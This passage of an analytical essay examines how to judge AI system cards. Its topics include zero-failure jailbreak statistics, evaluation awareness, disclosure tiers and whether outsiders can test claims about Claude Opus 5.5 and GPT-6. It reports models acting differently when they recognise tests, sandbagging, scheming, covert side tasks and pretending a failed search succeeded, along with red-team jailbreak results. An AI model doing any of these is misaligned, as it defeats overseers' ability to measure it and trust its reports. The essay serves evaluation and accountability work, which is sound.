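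STREAM therefore requires a card to state whether the developer set its thresholds before or after running the test. The best protection is pre-registration, which means publishing the thresholds in advance or giving them to a credible outsider. In another of STREAM's sample entries, a developer tells the British and American governments' AI institutes beforehand that it will raise a model's risk level if at least three of five conditions are met. Two of the conditions are that novices do at least 30 percentage points better with the model's help and that a red team gets past the safeguards at least 40% of the time. The institutes could then compare the final decision with this rule. The developer could still change its interpretation, but it would have to disclose the change.

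The criterion has a loophole, because a card gets full credit for stating *whether* the developer pre-registered how it would interpret the results, even if the answer is no. *MERCI Cards* (2026), a framework for testing language models in high-stakes fields, likewise calls for minimum scores to be set before results arrive, "precisely so a threshold cannot be chosen to fit a result". Its own trial had no such minimums, and the paper reports this as a finding. That disclosure at least warns readers not to treat the scores as a pass.

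In 2025, according to Reed and colleagues, OpenAI set thresholds in advance but used them only internally. Anthropic published a threshold for each benchmark but did not explain which combination of results would have changed its overall conclusion. Developers may reasonably prefer to weigh all the evidence together, because nobody can foresee every result. Reed and colleagues accept this and ask only for an indicative set of results that would signal a higher risk, which the developer could later revise. That seems a fair compromise, because readers would be able to see any revision.

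### What a test with no failures can show

Cards often report that testers tried to get past a model's safeguards and never succeeded. Readers then have to judge how much this shows about the safeguards, as doctors do about a drug when a trial finds no serious side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects, how many patients they studied, and for how long.

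The number of attempts limits what a test with no successes can show. If the attempts are independent and each has the same chance *p* of getting past the safeguards, the chance that all *n* fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%, so if the true rate were any higher, a run with no successes would happen less than 1 time in 20. For more than about 30 attempts, the bound is close to 3/*n*, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three.

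| Attempts, with no safeguard failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures that rate would produce in a million attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 95,000 |
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 |

The true rate may be far below the bound, or even zero, but the test gives the developer no statistical basis for promising fewer failures than the last column shows.

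Some cards may report no uncertainty for a result with no failures, because the usual formula for an error bar gives zero in that case. The formula relies on the central limit theorem, which works well only for large samples. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against using the formula for tests with fewer than a few hundred items.

The upper bound is also too low if the attempts aren't independent. Suppose the testers wrote ten jailbreaks and reworded each one 30 times. If all the versions of a jailbreak succeed or fail together, the testers have in effect made 10 attempts, not 300, and the upper bound is 26% instead of 1%. Ordinary benchmarks have a milder form of this problem when several questions concern the same text. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) found that allowing for such clusters can more than triple the standard error. Tripling the standard error is equivalent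 to having a ninth as many questions, because the standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size. With the same reduction, 300 attempts would be worth about 33, and the bound would be about 9%.

The bound applies only to the system the testers examined and the kind of attack they tried. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that models' scores on a test of biological safeguards change from one day to the next, which suggests that developers keep adjusting the safeguards.

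Testers can learn more from the same prompts by trying each one many times, because a prompt that fails once may still produce a dangerous answer one time in a thousand. A thousand attempts with such prompts would have about a 63% chance of producing at least one dangerous answer. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate each prompt's chance of producing a dangerous answer. They fit a trend to the ten highest chances and use it to predict the highest chance in a much larger set of prompts.

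In one study, researchers used 900 prompts to predict the risk of misuse across 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. A factor of ten is a wide margin, and the method assumes that real users' prompts come from the same pool as the testers'. A card with such a forecast would still be more informative than one that reported only "no failures".

### Models that recognise a test

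All of these calculations assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as in use. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) collects evidence that it may not. Anthropic examined the internal activity of its models and found signs that they believed they were being tested in about 26% of problems from a coding benchmark, 16% of problems from a destructive-coding test, and under 1% of real conversations. In an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a model behaved covertly more often when researchers suppressed its reasoning about its situation, and less often when they introduced the thought that it was being tested. The experiment is stronger evidence than the percentages because it shows that recognising a test can change behaviour.

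If a model recognises that it is being tested, that weakens some safety claims more than others. A model that does something dangerous in a test can do it, whether or not it recognised the test. But recognition weakens a claim that the model rarely misbehaves, and a claim that it stays below a threshold may be wrong. Vishwarupe and colleagues give an invented example in which a model schemes in 5% of test cases and the limit is 10%. If being tested lowers the rate by 20 percentage points, the rate in real use is 25%, well over the limit. Similarly, a model that recognises a weapons test might deliberately do badly, which could lead a developer to miss a capability but not to report one that the model lacks.

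Tests are often easy to distinguish from ordinary use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.2 sorted transcripts into these two categories. It identified at least 98.9% of the transcripts in every group of traditional tests and mistook only 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations for tests. Most of the tests were recognisable by their format, such as an exam-style question.

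Williams and colleagues at OpenAI take real conversations with an older model, remove everything after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. They count how often the new model misbehaves to predict the rate after release. In this test, the model shows signs of recognising that it is being tested about as rarely as in real use. For kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method was right 84% of the time about whether the rate would rise or fall. OpenAI's usual test of difficult prompts covers only some of these kinds. On those, the new method was right 92% of the time and the usual test 54%.

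The team's worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was of how often the model would use its browser as a calculator while pretending to search. They predicted 1.7 times per 100,000 replies, and the actual figure was 35.2. The method also can't find very rare dangers, since a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a sample of one million.

Even so, a forecast like this is a much better safety claim than most, because it gives a figure that later data can contradict. But only OpenAI can see the private conversations needed to check it. Outsiders can make their own forecasts from WildChat, a public collection of chats, but those forecasts were less accurate, and outsiders would still need OpenAI's figures to check them.

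Recognising a test doesn't always make a model behave better. *SayDo* (2026), a study of models controlling simulated robots, found that suspecting a test had no systematic effect on outcomes. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it suspected a test and 39% of those in which it did not. But in one episode, it reasoned that it was in a simulated test and that the right answer might be to refuse, then did the hazardous task anyway.

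A single figure for "evaluation awareness" isn't enough to show whether a model recognises tests and behaves differently in them. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compared six ways of measuring it in open models and found little correlation between the results. A model that seldom mentions being tested may still recognise tests and change its behaviour. Readers should look for which measure the developer used, and for a comparison of the model's behaviour in obvious tests and in realistic ones.

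### What developers can publish in place of hazardous details

Developers have good reasons to withhold some of what STREAM covers, such as a full set of weapons questions with correct answers, which could serve as a study guide. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, proposed three levels of disclosure for biological tests in Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025):

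| Who may see it | Information |
|---|---|
| The public | The purpose and general method of the test, the participants' expertise, the main results, the limitations, and an example question with hazardous details removed |
| Trusted experts, government agencies and other developers | Full descriptions of the threats, detailed methods, and how the testers enhanced the model |
| The developer, and others who need the information to act on it | Specific weaknesses in the model, training data and private test questions |

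Much of what STREAM requires fits in the public level. The main conflict is over elicitation details, which the Forum reserves mostly for trusted experts, though it concedes that many experts want them public. The Forum suggests developers could at least publish how many hours they spent enhancing the model. That would help a reader distinguish an afternoon's work from two months' work, but it wouldn't show whether the testers spent the time well.

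Example questions are easier to publish safely. In STREAM's sample, the developer blacks out the pathogen, the genetic change and the steps of the answer. A reader can still see that answering the question requires a detailed laboratory protocol, and that 54% of the other questions are easier or about as hard. This shows that the test goes beyond recalling facts.

STREAM gives credit for details that must stay secret if the developer shows them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and the card includes a statement from that body. An institute could confirm, for instance, that the elicitation followed good practice. The public would have to trust the institute, but would no longer have to rely on the developer's word alone.

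The Forum also wants disclosure to depend partly on the result. It makes sense not to disclose a weakness until someone has fixed it. But if developers publish details only when the results are reassuring, readers can't tell whether a short entry means the testers found something dangerous or tested very little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) suggests that developers set out their redaction criteria in advance, which would leave less to their discretion.

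Some of the experts the Frontier Model Forum consulted argue that a developer should disclose more when it claims that a model *lacks* a dangerous ability. If the claim is true, the evidence reveals no ability that anyone could misuse. The test questions could still help someone who uses a different model, but Heron's developer could publish the scores, the thresholds and the amount of effort put into testing without helping anyone build a weapon.

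If a developer can't show its evidence even to a confidential reviewer, it should claim less. Under the rules that Vishwarupe and colleagues propose for conference papers, such evidence could provide context but not support a conclusion that a model is below a threshold. Heron's developer could still report the 31% but could not use it as a reason for release.

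## Two system cards of September and October 2026 read claim by claim

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026 and published its system card the same day. OpenAI also released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna that day. Both are cheaper and less capable than its flagship, GPT-6 Astra (Franzen, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*). OpenAI dated its safety document on them 7 October and called it an "October 2026 update", so a reader first needs to find out whether it describes the versions launched in September or newer ones.

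Five questions apply to both documents: which version a claim covers, what the developer measured, what would refute the claim, who could find that out, and what the developer would then do. Anthropic's summary mostly gives conclusions, so it is hard to tell what would overturn them. OpenAI's card has a section for each test, but the tests themselves are hard to obtain.

### Six claims about Claude Opus 5.5

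Five of the claims in the table come from the card's executive summary. The claim about the behavioural audit is from the launch page, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026).

| Claim | Evidence given | Result that would refute it | Who could obtain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model helps with known biological and chemical weapons but not novel ones | Results close to those of Claude Mythos 5.1, with several of the same weaknesses | Specialists use the model to do work that normally takes rare experts | An external evaluator |
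| There is no indication that it can develop novel offensive cyber capabilities | Anthropic's own cyber tests | Records of such an indication | Only Anthropic |
| There is no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak | Anthropic's finding that the cyber safeguards are about as robust as those on Claude Fable 5.1 | Records of such a jailbreak from before the release | Only Anthropic |
| As an agent, it refuses malicious requests less often than any other model compared | Tests of coding and computer use without the product's extra safeguards | A lower refusal rate for one of the other models | An external evaluator |
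| It has the best scores of any model on Anthropic's behavioural audit | Thousands of simulated scenarios | A better score for another model on the same scenarios | An external evaluator |
| The risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is low | The August 2026 risk report | None stated in the summary | Only Anthropic |

### Known weapons but not novel ones

Anthropic makes two judgements about weapons. First, it treats Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1, which the Mythos 5.1 card describes as meaningful help for someone with a basic technical background who wants to make a known weapon. This is the cautious assumption, because if the model turned out to be useless for that purpose, Anthropic would only have applied stronger safeguards than it needed.

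Anthropic judges that Opus 5.5 falls short of CB-2, the level at which a model could stand in for the rare experts needed to make a novel weapon. Its main argument is that Opus 5.5 performed much like Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the threshold. Anthropic held its judgement about Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty", and if that judgement was wrong, the one about Opus 5.5 probably is too.

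A trial with human experts could provide better evidence. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's account of one from its November card for Claude Mythos 5.2. Some participants worked on a scenario about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and others on one about rare earths. Graders estimated that reproducing the reports without Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. At eight hours a day, that is 120 hours and about 67 hours, while participants in the November trial apparently had 16. But no report so far had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found that its models still overestimated how novel their ideas were.

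Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 falls short of CB-2, but asks what higher number would have triggered the threshold. Anthropic's summary doesn't give such a number for Opus 5.5 either, so readers can't tell whether a feasibility score of 6 or a saving of 30 working days would be enough. An external evaluator with the right specialists and a version of the model without safeguards could repeat the trial and get an alarming result. Anthropic could then reply that the model had sped up the experts' work without replacing any of them, and nobody could show from the summary that this was wrong.

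### What "critical-severity" leaves out

Anthropic's sentence is a "no evidence" claim, so a jailbreak discovered in October wouldn't contradict it. Only one discovered before 22 September would, and only Anthropic and the person who discovered it would know about it.

The word "critical" narrows the claim further. Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale when it made Claude Fable 5 available again this summer. According to IT Brief New Zealand, the scale runs from CJS-0 to CJS-4 and uses four measures, including how much capability the attacker gains and how broad the gain is. If "critical" means CJS-4, Anthropic could have found CJS-3 jailbreaks in Opus 5.5 and still written the same sentence. That sentence appears among the cyber results, so it also offers no assurance about jailbreaks that unlock help with biological weapons.

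The safeguards will probably change. Anthropic gave Opus 5.5 a "temporarily wider safety margin", so its classifiers (programs that detect and block dangerous requests) also block some harmless ones. Anthropic is working to reduce these mistakes. Once it narrows the margin, the September results will describe safeguards that are no longer in use.

The same paragraph of the card makes a more useful claim, that the cyber safeguards are "comparably robust" to those on Fable 5.1. Both models are generally available, so an evaluator could run the same attacks on both and compare success rates. "Comparably" is vague, but if an attack worked on 5% of attempts against one model and 40% against the other, Anthropic would have trouble defending the claim.

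The claim about novel cyber capabilities is less reassuring than it looks because it depends on the word "novel", which the summary doesn't define. Opus 5.5 did at least as well as Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 on every cyber test in the card, and three weeks earlier Anthropic had described Mythos 5.1 as having the strongest cyber abilities of any model it had released.

### The behavioural audit and the "low" rating

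Anthropic's automated audit puts a model into simulated situations and scores how it behaves. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*, reports that the audit used roughly 2,000 scenarios and that Opus 5.5 did better than recent Claude models on "nearly every measure". This implies that it did not do better on at least one measure, and a customer who cares about that behaviour would need to find that result in the card.

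An external evaluator who had Anthropic's scenarios and scoring instructions could rerun the audit. An evaluator without them could write 2,000 new scenarios and might learn more about the model, but a bad result wouldn't refute a claim about Anthropic's own test. Anthropic has broadened its alignment testing to cover longer tasks, impossible tasks and situations modelled on real incidents. That should improve the testing, but if the additions went into the audit, the comparison with older models is fair only if those models were tested on them too.

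The "low" rating for misalignment depends on a risk report that Anthropic published before Opus 5.5 came out. The report focuses on Claude Mythos 5 and another model identified only as "Model 2". One of its main claims is that severe, undetected misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is "very unlikely". Anthropic supports this with four lines of evidence: experience with its earlier models, experience with deliberately adversarial training, the way it trained the models in question, and its alignment tests. Anthropic says each of these makes such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

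Four moderate arguments can add up to a strong one if they are independent. To use invented numbers, suppose a reader starts with even odds that the misalignment exists, and each line of evidence halves the odds. The probability falls from 50% to about 6%. But if all four depend on the same assumption, for example that models don't behave better when they recognise a test, together they halve the odds only once, and the probability is 33%. A critic would therefore weaken the case more by refuting a shared assumption than by refuting any single line of evidence.

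In the risk report's section on limitations, Anthropic says its models might be better at acting covertly than it believes, or might recognise tests more often. This comes close to stating what would overturn the rating, and external evaluators could investigate both possibilities, but Anthropic doesn't say how much of either would change the rating. In the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic reported that the model was among the most capable it had tested at completing covert side tasks without detection, and took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. It still rated the risk as low. The risk report's argument requires that models are unlikely to have "strong" covert capabilities, and outsiders can't tell how close Mythos 5.1 came to that level.

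Evidence can change the rating. Anthropic raised it from "very low" because of incidents in cybersecurity tests, but outsiders did not learn that those incidents had affected the rating until Anthropic announced the new one.

### Six tests of GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna

OpenAI's document covers jailbreaks, health, factual mistakes, obedience to restrictions and deception, among other subjects. The table lists six of its tests and the claim that a good result on each would support. Checking a claim would require the same things whatever the score.

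| Test | What a good result would support | Result that would refute it | Who could obtain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks, including some spread over several messages | Users can rarely talk the models out of their safeguards | A clearly higher success rate for the same attacks | An external evaluator |
| Prompt injection | The models ignore hostile instructions hidden in material they read | The same | An external evaluator |
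| Respecting warnings | The models don't press on with a task after a warning | Frequent violations in the same tasks | An external evaluator |
| Broken search tool | The models don't pretend that a failed search worked | Frequent pretence in the same tasks | An external evaluator |
| HealthBench | The models answer health questions well | A clearly lower score under the same grading rules | The public |
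| Conversations in which users flagged mistakes | GPT-6 Sol makes about half as many mistakes as its predecessor | A similar number of mistakes from both models | Only OpenAI |

The HealthBench results are the easiest to check. Anthropic reports results on the same benchmark for its own models in the Fable 5.1 card, so OpenAI's competitors can evidently run it. To check the jailbreak and prompt injection results, an evaluator would need OpenAI's prompts and scoring rules, and developers usually withhold these.

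An outside programmer could build a version of the broken search test by connecting GPT-6 Sol to a search tool that returns only errors, asking it a hundred questions and counting how often it claims to have found something. Forty false claims would be a serious finding even if OpenAI's own test had found very few. They would not show that OpenAI misreported its result, because the questions and the tool would be different.

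*OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Sol and Luna, Cutting API Prices by 50%* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that Sol makes about half as many factual mistakes as its predecessor on an internal test. OpenAI built the test from real conversations in which users had flagged mistakes, and removed identifying details. The test is more realistic than an exam, but it could make a new model look better than it is.

Suppose the old model and the new one are equally good, and each gets any given question wrong half the time, at random. OpenAI collects 1,000 conversations in which the old model made a mistake and gives the same questions to the new model, which gets 500 wrong. The new model seems to make half as many mistakes, although it is no better. OpenAI could remove this effect by giving the questions to the old model again, which would also get about 500 wrong. But if each model has its own weak subjects,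 the new model would still look better, because the collection would contain more questions from the old model's weak subjects.

OpenAI may well have allowed for this, but to confirm it, a checker would need to know which model wrote the flagged answers and whether the old model answered the questions a second time. Rerunning the test would require the conversations, which OpenAI has good privacy reasons not to share.

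The new models succeed GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna, and the GPT-5.6 card shows how OpenAI words its judgements about dangerous capabilities. OpenAI wrote in July that it was "treating" all three GPT-5.6 models as High capability in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk. Like Anthropic's CB-1 judgement, this is a precaution, so no test result would count much against it. OpenAI also wrote that none of the models reached High in AI self-improvement, which a strong outside result could refute. It added that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risks, which is both a prediction about how well the safeguards work and a judgement about how much risk is acceptable. An evaluator could test the prediction, but would need to know what OpenAI considers sufficient before the result could count against the whole claim.

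### Results reported against the developer's interest

Anthropic reports several unflattering results for Opus 5.5:

- It refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models compared in the agentic tests.
- It gave harmless responses to single harmful requests slightly less often than Opus 5, mainly on illegal substances.
- In longer conversations, it got worse on tracking and surveillance and on influence operations, although it improved on biological weapons.
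- It was more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions, even though it matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt injection test in the card.

Anthropic had no obvious reason to invent a low refusal rate, so readers can be fairly confident that its testers found one. American courts apply the same reasoning when they admit some hearsay that damages the speaker's own interests, because people seldom make such statements unless they believe them.

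The admission is less damaging to Anthropic than it might seem, because Opus 5.5 also helped with harmless and dual-use security tasks at the highest rate of the models compared, and security professionals often complain about models that refuse legitimate work. Suppose an old model refuses 90% of malicious requests and 20% of harmless ones, while a new one refuses 80% and 5%. Some customers would prefer the new one. If it still refused 20% of harmless requests, it would have no improvement to offset the drop in malicious requests refused. A reader therefore needs both rates to judge how bad the result is. Anthropic also ran these tests without the additional safeguards it uses in its products, so attackers may get less help from the products than the model gave in the tests.

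Such admissions may make the rest of the card more believable. They show that the tests can produce a bad result, and a test that every model passes is useless. They also suggest that Anthropic doesn't drop a test whenever the result is disappointing. Its Mythos 5.1 card from three weeks earlier had sections on malicious coding, malicious computer use, influence campaigns and prompt injection. Regular readers would have noticed if the Opus 5.5 summary had left one out, but it covers all four.

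But Anthropic's admission of more failures on questions about illegal drugs is weak evidence of whether its biologists tried hard enough to draw out the model's knowledge of weapons. Different staff probably ran the two tests, and much more depends on the weapons result. If Opus 5.5 had reached CB-2, Anthropic might have had to delay the release or add safeguards, while a slightly lower score on drug questions required neither. Readers would therefore learn most from admissions that would force a developer to take steps like these.

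Anthropic's influence campaign test measures how well a model plans and runs a simulated covert campaign. A helpful-only variant of Mythos 5.1 scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its Tier 2 threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic reported the score but called it "inconclusive" because the test seemed too easy for current models and its targets were simulated people.

Both reasons are sensible, but the test can't rule the ability out either. Three weeks later, a similar variant of Opus 5.5 scored slightly below Mythos 5.1 and above Opus 5 on Anthropic's influence campaign test. A developer that calls a bad result inconclusive is more convincing when it also names the test that would resolve the question.

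The launch page also puts one result more favourably than the card. Anthropic describes Opus 5.5 on the page as "more resistant than Opus 5 to prompt injection", but reports in the card that it performed "similarly or better". Readers who have seen only the announcement would do well to check the card.

OpenAI reports damaging results too, including that British government testers jailbroke GPT-5.3-Codex. This admission is more valuable than most of Anthropic's because it concerns a safeguard OpenAI relied on for the release.

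### How many of the claims outsiders could test

The count below assigns each of the 12 claims to the widest group that could obtain a result that would refute it. A claim goes to the public if the product on sale and published materials are enough to test it. It goes to external evaluators if they would also need something that developers usually keep private but can share, such as prompts or a model without safeguards. It goes to the developer alone if the refuting result would be in private records or conversations, or if the developer has not stated what would refute the claim. Each claim is judged exactly as worded.

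| | The public | An external evaluator | Only the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 1 | 7 | 4 |

The claim about novel weapons was the hardest to place. Anthropic describes the threshold in words, so an evaluator could collect evidence against the claim, but it could just as well go in the last column because Anthropic states no score. Two other claims would move out of the last column if read more loosely, because outsiders could refute the stronger claims that result. Many readers will take "no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak" to mean that no such jailbreak exists, and "no indication" of novel cyber capabilities to mean that the model has none.

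Two documents are far too few to draw conclusions about the industry, and the selection covers a range of subjects but isn't random. The rows also don't show that OpenAI is more open than Anthropic. All six OpenAI claims are about test scores, which are easier to check than overall judgements, and Anthropic's card also contains dozens of scores. The only claim the public could test is about the quality of health advice. This fits Vishwarupe and colleagues' view that the most important claims are the hardest to reproduce, but a single claim is very weak evidence for it.

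A claim that someone could test may still be untested. Anthropic names two outside testers of Opus 5.5 on its launch page, METR and Frontier Design. METR (2026) had ten business days of access and studied only the model's effect on AI research. It did not assess alignment or try to verify claims about Anthropic's thresholds, so its work supports none of the six claims in the table. A hurried reader could miss this because Anthropic mentions "external testing" in the same part of the summary as its judgements on weapons and misalignment.

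The public has a better chance of checking capability scores. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)* gives the results of ten benchmarks, which cost the firm $8,708 to run on this model. At least two of them, Terminal-Bench 4.0 and Humanity's Last Exam, also appear in Anthropic's launch table.

Outsiders can't fully check Anthropic's comparison of Opus 5.5 with Opus 5. Maier (2026), in *Both Columns, One Vendor*, points out that Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 at maximum effort but doesn't state the effort setting for Opus 5 on the launch page. Part of the gain on one science benchmark, from 29.0% to 58.7%, could come from the setting. An outside firm could run both models at the same setting, but it would be making its own comparison instead of repeating Anthropic's. Maier therefore goes too far in concluding that nobody outside the company can check the comparison.

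### A Google card under the same questions

Google DeepMind's card for Gemini 3.5 Flash, published in May 2026, offers much less to test. Google says the model is safer than its predecessor but omits the violation rates, so an evaluator who measured a rate of 6% could not tell whether it agreed with the card. The card's other main safety claim, that the model is unlikely to reach any of Google's capability thresholds, relies mostly on tests of Gemini 3.1 Pro. Under the counting rule above, both claims are assigned to external evaluators.

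In *Claude Opus 4.5*, Mowshowitz made the related complaint that Google often said it had run a test on Gemini 3 Pro, an earlier model, and learned a lot from it, but withheld the results. He found that Anthropic did the same several times in its 150-page card for Opus 4.5.

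## Testing a card's claims against outside evidence

The public could test only one of the 12 claims about Claude Opus 5.5 and the two GPT-6 models, but an external evaluator could test seven more. How much an outsider can refute depends mainly on access. Anyone with an account can rerun a published test. With the developer's help, an evaluator can test a model before release, perhaps a version with fewer safeguards. A few outsiders have also read developers' internal records, which they need in order to check claims about the company itself, such as how much AI speeds up its research.

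### Rerunning a published test

An outsider can refute a reported score by rerunning the test on the same version of the model, with the same questions, settings and scoring rules. Suppose the developer of Heron 2, the invented model from earlier sections, reports that the model refuses 94% of the prompts in a public test, and an outsider tries 500 of them. If the 94% is right, about 19 in 20 such reruns would give a rate between 92% and 96%. A rate of 85% would be very hard to explain by chance, but if the developer had not published its settings, it could blame a difference in them.

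Few outsiders seem to have rerun a safety test from a system card and published the result, because developers seldom make this possible. Of the 13 companies in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, only IBM published enough for outsiders to repeat its risk tests. Vishwarupe and colleagues chose Claude Mythos Preview as an example because Anthropic had been unusually cooperative about it, but still concluded that third parties could not reproduce the safety claims.

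Readers sometimes compare figures from two developers instead. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 did not explain exactly what one of its tests measured, so Mowshowitz used a result for GPT-5.4 Thinking from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 card to guess how GPT-5.5 would do. The comparison is useful because Anthropic has no reason to flatter a rival's model, but a result from Anthropic's test can't show that OpenAI misreported the result of its own test.

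A rerun is most informative soon after release, because a model's score can change later, as GPT-5.2 Thinking's did between December and July.

Outsiders can do more by running their own tests. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report METR's tests of public models on abilities that matter for AI research. They found these abilities increasingly hard to measure. Epoch AI examined four measures of AI progress and found strong evidence on three that progress had sped up, compared with a straight-line trend from 2023 onward. The best fit had separate trends for reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and other models. The reasoning models improved about two to three times as fast.

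These are findings about the industry's pace. They can't show how much of one company's pace comes from using AI to do the research.

### Testing before release

An evaluator with early access can refute a claim that a model lacks an ability, or that its safeguards hold, by getting the model to do what the developer says it can't or won't do. The UK's AI Security Institute did this when it jailbroke GPT-5.3-Codex.

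The institute's evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 could have revealed a disagreement with Anthropic about the model's cyber abilities. But it could not settle whether Anthropic's overall risk assessment was right, because parts of the risk report remained redacted and, as Vishwarupe and colleagues point out, Anthropic had relied substantially on its own methods to test the model's capabilities. The institute has continued to test Anthropic's models, and the July card for Claude Opus 5 includes its tests on a cyber range, a simulated network that testers can attack without doing damage.

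A pre-release evaluator may depend heavily on the developer for information. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on material from Anthropic and on background knowledge of earlier models. Anthropic supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee who tracks AI's effect on research. METR also ran a few tests of its own over ten business days, including one in which the model had to carry out open-ended research and write a report. These tests would probably not have revealed a mistake in one of Anthropic's 212 scores.

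In the card, Anthropic assesses that the model remained well below human researchers and accelerated the company's research in line with current trends. Anthropic sums up METR's work in one sentence, saying that it "produced findings consistent with this assessment". That is a weak claim, because a few tests can be consistent with several different rates of acceleration.

Anthropic used nearly the same sentence in the Opus 5.5 card, right after reporting that AI had not doubled the company's pace of development. METR had looked at the related question of whether AI was already "dramatically" accelerating research at Anthropic or would do so with Opus 5.5. It had not set out to verify any threshold.

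Evaluators can also ask the developer for specific assurances. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, it answered an "assurance checklist" from METR. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the answers made METR more confident that its results were not misleading. METR also used AI to review the model's reasoning. This review uncovered many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. The checklist answers are still only OpenAI's word, but a precise written answer is easier to prove false later than a general promise to cooperate.

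### Reviewing internal records

Testing a released model cannot refute a claim about what happens inside a company. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR assess the risk from misaligned AI agents working inside the companies. Such agents may run on models that have no system card yet. METR stated that, except where it noted otherwise, none of the companies had redacted anything important to METR's conclusions.

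A reviewer can also find that the evidence for a claim is too weak, whether or not the claim is true. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks from automated AI research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used AI models. METR criticised the survey's sample size and framing, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

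Much of the evidence behind the February report was not public. METR had seen some of it through other work with Anthropic, so ordinary readers had even less basis than METR for judging the conclusion.

### Has AI doubled the pace of Anthropic's research?

Anthropic's safety framework has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the July 2026 version. To meet the threshold, Anthropic must see its models' capabilities improve, or expect them to improve, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. AI must also be a plausible cause, rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs. Anthropic had updated the threshold since its previous risk report, so METR's criticism in May concerned an older version.

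In its August risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The comparison is with how fast the work would go without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Anthropic was less certain in the private version that METR read. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below 2, and that Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

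On 22 September, Anthropic reported in the Opus 5.5 card that its internal measures did not show "a sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration in the pace of development". In early November, it told investors in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" that threshold.

METR published two documents on 5 November. In one, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Brinsa reports that METR also calculated a factor of 1.97 from one leading indicator in the private report, and thought that describing it as roughly two was more informative than describing it as less than two.

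The second document, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), contains METR's own estimate. METR worked on the assessment at Anthropic for 11 weeks, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR's evaluators did not try the unreleased models themselves.

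METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR found that this score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

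The interval covers errors in each model's score, but not uncertainty about which models to include. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR said this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

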